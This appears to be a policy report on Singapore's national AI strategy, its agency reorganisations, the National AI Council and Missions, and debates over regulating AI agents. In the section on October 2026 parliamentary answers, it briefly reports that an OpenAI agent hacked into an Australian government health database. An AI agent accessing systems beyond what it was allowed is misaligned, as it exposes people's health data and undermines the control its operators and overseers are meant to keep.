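The next day, Cai asked whether the government was considering strict liability, under which a company would have to pay for harm even if it had not been careless (MDDI, 2026). A language model's outputs are partly random, so it can cause serious harm even after a company has taken reasonable precautions. Without strict liability, the victim may then have no one to hold responsible.

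The government defends voluntary guidelines partly on the grounds that they are more flexible than laws. It argues that officials cannot foresee every risk, and that a law passed too early may be hard to enforce or miss the real problem. With voluntary guidelines, it says, regulators can learn what works before they make anything compulsory.

Finance offers some support for this. MAS began with the FEAT principles in 2018, and on 7 October 2026 it issued guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions (Xinhua, *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions*, 2026). The guidelines set out what MAS expects of the companies it supervises, so they are harder to ignore than general advice. But they take effect only in October 2027, nine years after FEAT. MAS also plans to consult the industry in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance (Benicia Tan, *MAS rolls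 out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, 2026).

The other part of the defence is that existing law already covers many harms. In July 2026 Alex Yeo asked what level of risk would justify regulation. MDDI (2026) answered that police can already use the Online Criminal Harms Act against scams that involve AI, and that parliament had passed a law against manipulated videos and images of election candidates. The ministry did not set a threshold, but said that before regulating it would consider how people use the technology, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures work.

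The argument from existing law is strong for scams, which are illegal whether or not they use AI. It is much weaker for automated decisions, because a rejected applicant may never learn that software was involved, and so may never complain. Yeo had also asked whether the government would require human oversight of such decisions. The ministry made no commitment in its reply and instead cited the Workplace Fairness Act, which it still described as "upcoming".

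MDDI has since used the July reply as its standard answer. It referred back to the reply when another member asked about tighter requirements for agents, and it cited the same three factors when asked about mandatory disclosure for AI in healthcare and AI that affects children.

The government said in its May 2026 update that it is assessing the need for a general AI law and "will not hesitate to regulate or legislate where necessary and effective". As of July 2026, Singapore still relied on existing laws and voluntary frameworks, according to Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation In Singapore And Hong Kong* (2026).

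### The October 2026 answers on AI agents

This position came under more pressure after an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government health database in June 2026. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the authorities weeks later, according to AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026). At least three members of Singapore's parliament then asked how their government was managing such risks.

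Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, replied on 6 October that no Singapore agency had received a report of an attack by an unsupervised AI agent. She added that the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI. The next day Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in the same ministry, told parliament that existing guidelines and regulations apply to agents and that the government was reviewing how to strengthen them.

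Tan Kiat How's answer closely repeated the ministry's reply of October 2025, including the description of agent risks as "extensions of existing challenges". IMDA had published and updated the agentic framework in between, but that framework is voluntary, and the ministry was still reviewing the rules that companies have to follow.

Another member, Alex Yam, asked whether AI developers must promptly notify the authorities of incidents. Tan Kiat How did not point to any such duty. The minister said Singapore "certainly welcomes" companies that take responsibility, but that organisations had to protect themselves because attackers would not announce what they were doing. That is true of criminals, but it does not really answer the question, which was about a developer that knew of a breach and took weeks to report it. The minister added that the government would keep reviewing its rules on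 incident reporting. Elysia Tan (2026) reports in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* that regulators already work with operators of critical infrastructure on safeguards, some of them compulsory.

In November Tin Pei Ling, a member of parliament, proposed a national registry where anyone could check an AI agent's identity and what it is permitted to do. Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, supported the aim but said the government would first build on standards emerging in industry. The government will decide later whether a national registry is necessary. MAS is developing a system that checks an agent's identity and authority before a financial transaction goes through. IMDA is exploring with Google, Cloudflare and others whether the internet's domain name system could be used to identify agents.

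## The second strategy and the end of the office

In October 2023, the government merged SNDGO, the National AI Office's parent organisation, into a larger group. The second national strategy followed six weeks later. Within another five months, the government had renamed the office the National AI Group, apparently without a public announcement.

### The merger of October 2023

On 12 September 2023 the government told its staff that it would combine the Smart Nation and Digital Government Group, made up of SNDGO and GovTech, with the part of the communications ministry (MCI) that dealt with the digital economy, data, online regulation and cybersecurity. The combined Smart Nation Group belonged to the Prime Minister's Office, but MCI administered it from 23 October.

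The official reason, in MDDI's *Smart Nation and Digital Government Group and MCI to merge* (2023), was that a merged group could better advance "the full range of the digital agenda". The two sides were already designing digital strategies together. Their work overlapped on AI, for example, where SNDGO had the National AI Office and the first strategy, while MCI answered for AI regulation in parliament.

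Josephine Teo was already the minister for both sides of the merger and stayed in both posts, and agencies such as GovTech and IMDA kept their structures. The announcement does not mention AI or the office, so it gives no reason to think the government merged the groups because it was unhappy with the office's work.

### From National AI Office to National AI Group

The name "National AI Office" last appears in a dated record on 4 December 2023, on the website of the Singapore Conference on AI. The earliest dated record of the new name, "National AI Group", is a copy of the Singapore Government Directory from 3 May 2024, which lists the group under MCI, so the name changed between those dates. A third name, "AI Group", appears in the undated job notice for a manager in government AI. It may have been an intermediate name or just a short form.

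In May 2024 He Ruimin headed the group as Chief AI Officer, and Andrea Phua was senior director. He Ruimin's email address was at the Prime Minister's Office and Phua's was at MCI, as one would expect, since the group belonged to the Prime Minister's Office and MCI ran it. The entry did not list Weng Wanyi, the office's last known director, but it named only two people, so Weng may still have worked there.

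MCI became the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) on 8 July 2024. By 20 November 2026 the Singapore Government Directory listed He Ruimin as "Government Chief AI Officer", with an MDDI email address, and Melanie Huang as senior director. The group was still on the same floor of the same building. The longer title could mean that the post now focuses on the government's own use of AI, but the unit is still called "National", and the post seems to have no public description.

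The directory also does not show whom He Ruimin reports to. The best evidence is still the job notice, which placed the AI Group under the permanent secretary for Smart Nation, though the reporting line may have changed since.

### What the second strategy changed

Lawrence Wong, then deputy prime minister, launched NAIS 2.0 at the conference's opening dinner on 4 December 2023. According to MDDI's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2 to uplift Singapore's social and economic potential* (2023), the plan covered the next three to five years and had two goals. "Excellence" meant becoming very good at a few areas of AI, and "empowerment" meant helping people and businesses use AI with confidence.

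The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps a database of national AI policies. Its entry for Singapore, the OECD's *National AI Strategy 2.0* (2025), sets out three shifts from the first strategy:

- **From Opportunity to Necessity.** The first strategy treated AI as something good to have. Under the second, people need to know how to use it.
- **From Local to Global.** Companies and researchers in Singapore should aim to lead the world and work with the best teams abroad.
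- **From Projects to Systems.** The government would move beyond flagship National AI Projects and build the resources, skills and infrastructure to use AI at scale.

The third shift mattered most for a coordinating unit. Under NAIS 1.0, a coordinator could help the team behind one project, such as freight planning, get the data it needed. Under NAIS 2.0, the government would develop data-sharing technology that hauliers, banks and hospitals could all use. That could help far more people than five projects, but its success is harder to judge because a better "ecosystem" has no obvious end point, unlike a project to get an eye-screening tool into clinics.

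NAIS 2.0 groups its ten enablers into three systems. The first, "activity drivers", covers industry, government and research. The second, "people and communities", covers talent, the wider workforce's capabilities, and places where AI specialists can meet. The third, "infrastructure and environment", covers computing power, data, trust and international leadership. Computing power was not one of the five enablers in 2019. By 2023, graphics processing units, the chips that train and run most large AI models, were scarce worldwide.

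The strategy lists 15 actions under its enablers. The government set a numerical target for only one, Action 6, which would raise the number of "AI practitioners" to 15,000. The strategy defines practitioners as technology workers who build and deploy AI systems, as distinct from "creators", who do leading research, and "users", who apply finished products. Other actions begin with verbs such as "strengthen" and "intensify", and have no figure to show when they are complete.

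### Who wrote the second strategy

MCI had primary responsibility for developing and implementing NAIS 2.0, according to the OECD entry. Singapore's contact point submitted the entry in July 2025, so it should reflect the government's view. But the entry uses MCI's old name, a year after the ministry was renamed, and does not identify a unit within it. MCI and the Smart Nation Group issued the launch announcement jointly.

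Work on the strategy began before the merger. In July 2023, 27 AI professionals with ties to Singapore flew home to advise the government, and their meeting "helped shape" the strategy, according to the *NAIS update* (Government of Singapore, 2026). The National AI Office was then still part of SNDGO and responsible for setting the national AI agenda, so its staff very likely took some part in drafting the strategy.

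There is no direct evidence that they did, however. Neither the launch announcement nor any of the 15 actions mentions the office. The clearest link is the conference where Wong launched the strategy, whose website listed Weng, the head of the office, as "Conference Director". Weng therefore seems to have run the event, but that does not show who wrote the strategy.

The strategy also gave much of the work to agencies with the relevant expertise, which would write and lead their own AI strategies in areas such as healthcare and education. The government would coordinate the resources they needed, including central funding, data from other agencies and computing power. This coordination was close to what the office had done, but the government did not assign it to a named unit.

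### From a dispersed approach to a council of ministers

In September 2025 Poh Li San, a member of parliament, asked whether the government would set up a national AI task force to create solutions for industry. MDDI (2025) replied that NAIS 2.0 encouraged the main organisations in each field to take charge of their own AI work, and did not "presume that a centralised entity is best suited for this purpose". The government would step in where it could help, and the ministry gave the example of a centre that brings manufacturers, researchers and start-ups together to work on problems such as predicting when machines will fail.

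Less than five months later, on 12 February 2026, Wong announced a National AI Council, which he would chair (MustShareNews, *‘Fear cannot be S’pore’s response’*, 2026). Poh had asked about a body that would build AI tools, while the council directs other people's work, so the announcement did not directly contradict the September answer. But the government had clearly become keener on central direction.

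The council has three functions, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Annex C-1* (2026). It gives strategic direction to the national AI strategy, commissions "AI Missions" in priority sectors, and can "unlock regulations and resources" to get AI into use faster. Wong was also finance minister, and the other six members at the start were:

- Gan Kim Yong, deputy prime minister and minister for trade and industry
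- Ong Ye Kung, minister for health and coordinating minister for social policies
- Josephine Teo, minister for digital development and information
- Tan See Leng, minister for manpower, who also had charge of energy and science and technology
- Chee Hong Tat, minister for national development, who was also deputy chairman of MAS
- Jeffrey Siow, acting minister for transport and senior minister of state for finance

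A company that wanted to train a diagnostic model on patient records from public hospitals would need the health ministry's agreement, an interpretation of the data protection rules and perhaps some public money. Officials in a coordinating office can bring the parties together and propose a compromise, but if the health ministry refuses, they can only take the dispute to someone more senior. On the council, the ministers for health and digital development sit with a prime minister who also controls the budget, so they can settle the dispute themselves.

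The difference is one of degree, since SNDGO also answered to a committee of ministers, which always gave the office a route to political authority. But that committee covered all of digital government and the prime minister did not lead it, while the council deals only with AI. The annex gives the council no budget or legal powers of its own, but its members hardly need them because they already run the ministries that would have to act.

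A council of ministers needs officials to prepare its papers and check that agencies carry out its decisions. No public source seems to name the council's secretariat. The Ministry of Finance directs questions about both the council and the Missions to MDDI, where the National AI Group is the obvious unit to do this work. If the group is the secretariat, it has a much stronger position than the office it succeeded, because its requests would have the backing of the prime minister's council.

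### How the Missions compare with the 2019 projects

The government chose four sectors for its National AI Missions. Together they produced about 40 per cent of Singapore's GDP in 2025, according to the *NAIS update*. For each sector, the table lists earlier national projects and the ministers on the original council whose posts were closely related to it.

| Mission sector | Related ministers on the council | Earlier national projects |
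|---|---|---|
| Advanced manufacturing | Gan, Tan | None |
| Connectivity (air, sea and land transport) | Siow | Freight planning |
| Finance | Wong, Chee | NovA! and COSMIC, announced in 2021 |
| Healthcare | Ong | Chronic disease |

Education and municipal services had projects in 2019 but have no Mission, and the education minister was not one of the council's original members. Like the 2019 projects, the Missions are meant to solve problems, but the government also wants those problems to be hard enough to attract leading AI companies to Singapore, where they would develop products to sell elsewhere.

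In his budget speech, Wong said that each Mission would be "anchored in clear objectives" (Singapore Budget's *Harness AI As A Strategic Advantage*). The aims are to build factories that can compete globally in manufacturing and to automate more of the work at the airport and seaport in connectivity, but these are still broad. Finance has the most public detail, because Gan, who also chairs MAS, announced three Missions for it on 18 November 2026: preventing financial crime, financing smaller businesses and making AI agents' transactions safe (Gan's *Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong*, 2026).

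The financial crime Mission addresses a problem similar to the one in freight. A scammer can move a victim's money through several banks within minutes, and each bank sees only the transfers it handles. Five banks are already pooling transaction data in a trial that uses AI models to look for patterns across all of them, as Chiang (2026) reports in *S’pore unveils AI missions to fight financial crime, improve SME financing*. MAS will start a design study in early 2027 to decide how a permanent system should work and who should govern it.

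MAS has a big advantage over the National AI Office because it supervises the banks, which gives them good reason to cooperate when it asks. The office had to persuade hauliers to share data with their competitors. COSMIC was already meant to pool data against financial crime in 2021, and it is unclear how the new system would relate to it.

The other two finance Missions are at an earlier stage. For business loans, AI companies will test their tools on synthetic data, which imitates real records without exposing borrowers' details. The trials should show whether richer data helps lenders judge a small company's ability to repay. For agents, the government will work with industry on controlled tests, for example by building conditions into a payment so that an agent cannot exceed its authority. Chiang reports no target for lower scam losses, cheaper loans or the number of payments that agents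 make, and the only date is for the start of the design study. The Missions have improved little in this respect since the 2019 projects, most of which also lacked dates and measures of success.

Tan Chong Huat and Tan Poh Hwee had raised a similar concern in The Straits Times three months earlier, in *Singapore has an AI strategy, but does it have a deployment plan?* (2026). They argued that pilot projects show effort but not whether AI creates economic value, and that the Missions should lead to systems in everyday use. The 2019 projects support their argument. SELENA+ is the most convincing of the five because it went into everyday use.

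The Missions are also somewhat at odds with the shift "From Projects to Systems", because the government again chose a few flagship efforts two years after promising to move beyond flagship projects. The new ones are larger, and the ten enablers are supposed to supply them with data, computing power and skilled workers, so the two approaches can work together. But the return to named priorities suggests that building general capacity was not enough by itself.

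### The May 2026 update and progress so far

Teo announced an update to the strategy on 20 May 2026. It kept the ten enablers and gave each a new priority. It also renamed "Placemaking", which had been about a physical site, to "Ecosystem Integration" (MDDI, *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy*, 2026). The table summarises what the government promised in 2023, what it reported in the update, and what it plans to do next.

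| Enabler | Promise in 2023 | Reported by May 2026 | New priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | Attract AI centres of excellence | Centres at over 70 companies | Missions and wider adoption |
| Government | More productive public service | Over 73,000 officers use the Pair assistant each month | Make AI routine in agencies |
| Research | Update national research plans | New plan with over S$1 billion for 2025 to 2030 | Both fundamental and applied research |
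| Talent | 15,000 practitioners; top researchers | "Good momentum", but no count | Experts in other fields who can also use AI |
| Capabilities | More adoption and training | AI use among smaller companies rose from 4.2% to 14.5% | AI skills across the workforce |
| Ecosystem Integration | An "iconic" AI site | Lorong AI, a pilot co-working space | Closer links at home and abroad |
| Compute | Much more computing power | Support for over 350 companies | Efficient AI and sufficient computing power |
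| Data | Privacy technology and government data | Nine real uses of privacy technology | Data for particular sectors |
| Trusted environment | Updated governance and security | Frameworks for generative AI and agents | Better governance and public confidence |
| International leadership | Become a reliable partner on AI | Two international meetings on AI safety research | A hub for exchange between countries |

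Most of these results are counts of activity, such as companies opening AI centres, which may or may not earn them anything. The government gives some examples of benefits, such as a defect detection system at the manufacturer Sunningdale, where early trials suggested savings of more than $150,000 a year for each product. But that figure is a projection, and one company's result cannot be generalised to more than 70.

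The adoption figures are better evidence because they cover the whole economy. Among larger companies, AI use rose from 44.0 to 62.5 per cent between 2023 and 2024. But the strategy came out at the very end of 2023, just as generative AI was spreading worldwide, and many companies would have started using AI anyway. Pair has a similar timing problem, since the 2023 strategy already cited it among the government's existing tools.

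The promise of 15,000 practitioners is the easiest to check, and the government seems to be behind on it. It planned to triple the pool over five years, so it must have started with about 5,000. At an even pace, the pool would have reached about 7,000 by the end of 2024. The Economic Development Board's *Singapore doubles down on AI with 800 new training spaces* (2025) reports that IMDA put the number of AI professionals at more than 6,000 in 2025. IMDA may have used a different definition, and training schemes often start slowly. But the 800 new places announced with that figure would fill less than a tenth of the remaining gap of about 9,000. Most of the rest would have to come from universities, other retraining schemes and recruitment abroad.

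The government has not published a new count but has added other targets. Over three years, it wants to help 100,000 workers become "AI bilingual", meaning they know their own field well and can use AI in it, like an accountant who can redesign an audit with AI. It also wants to improve the skills of 40,000 technology workers. The change of emphasis is reasonable because AI tools have become much easier for non-specialists to use, but it also makes the original target less prominent when progress towards it looks slow.

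Some smaller promises are only partly complete. Action 9 called for an "iconic" site, and the government first tried Lorong AI, which held more than 150 events in its first year. The permanent site, an AI park called Kampong AI, was still a plan in May 2026. Action 12 raised the possibility of a "data concierge" to help AI developers find government datasets and get permission to use them. The update's chapter on data does not mention the concierge, but it reports legal changes that clarify when public agencies can share data with outside organisations.

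The council can settle disputes between Singapore's ministries, but the country's access to computing power now depends partly on US government decisions. In November 2026 the United States began to require licences for exporting advanced chips to five countries, including Singapore, or for giving them remote access to such chips. *Singapore unveils national AI missions for finance amid US chip restrictions* (Low, 2026) reports that Singapore's authorities are assessing the effect on companies and talking to American officials about access.
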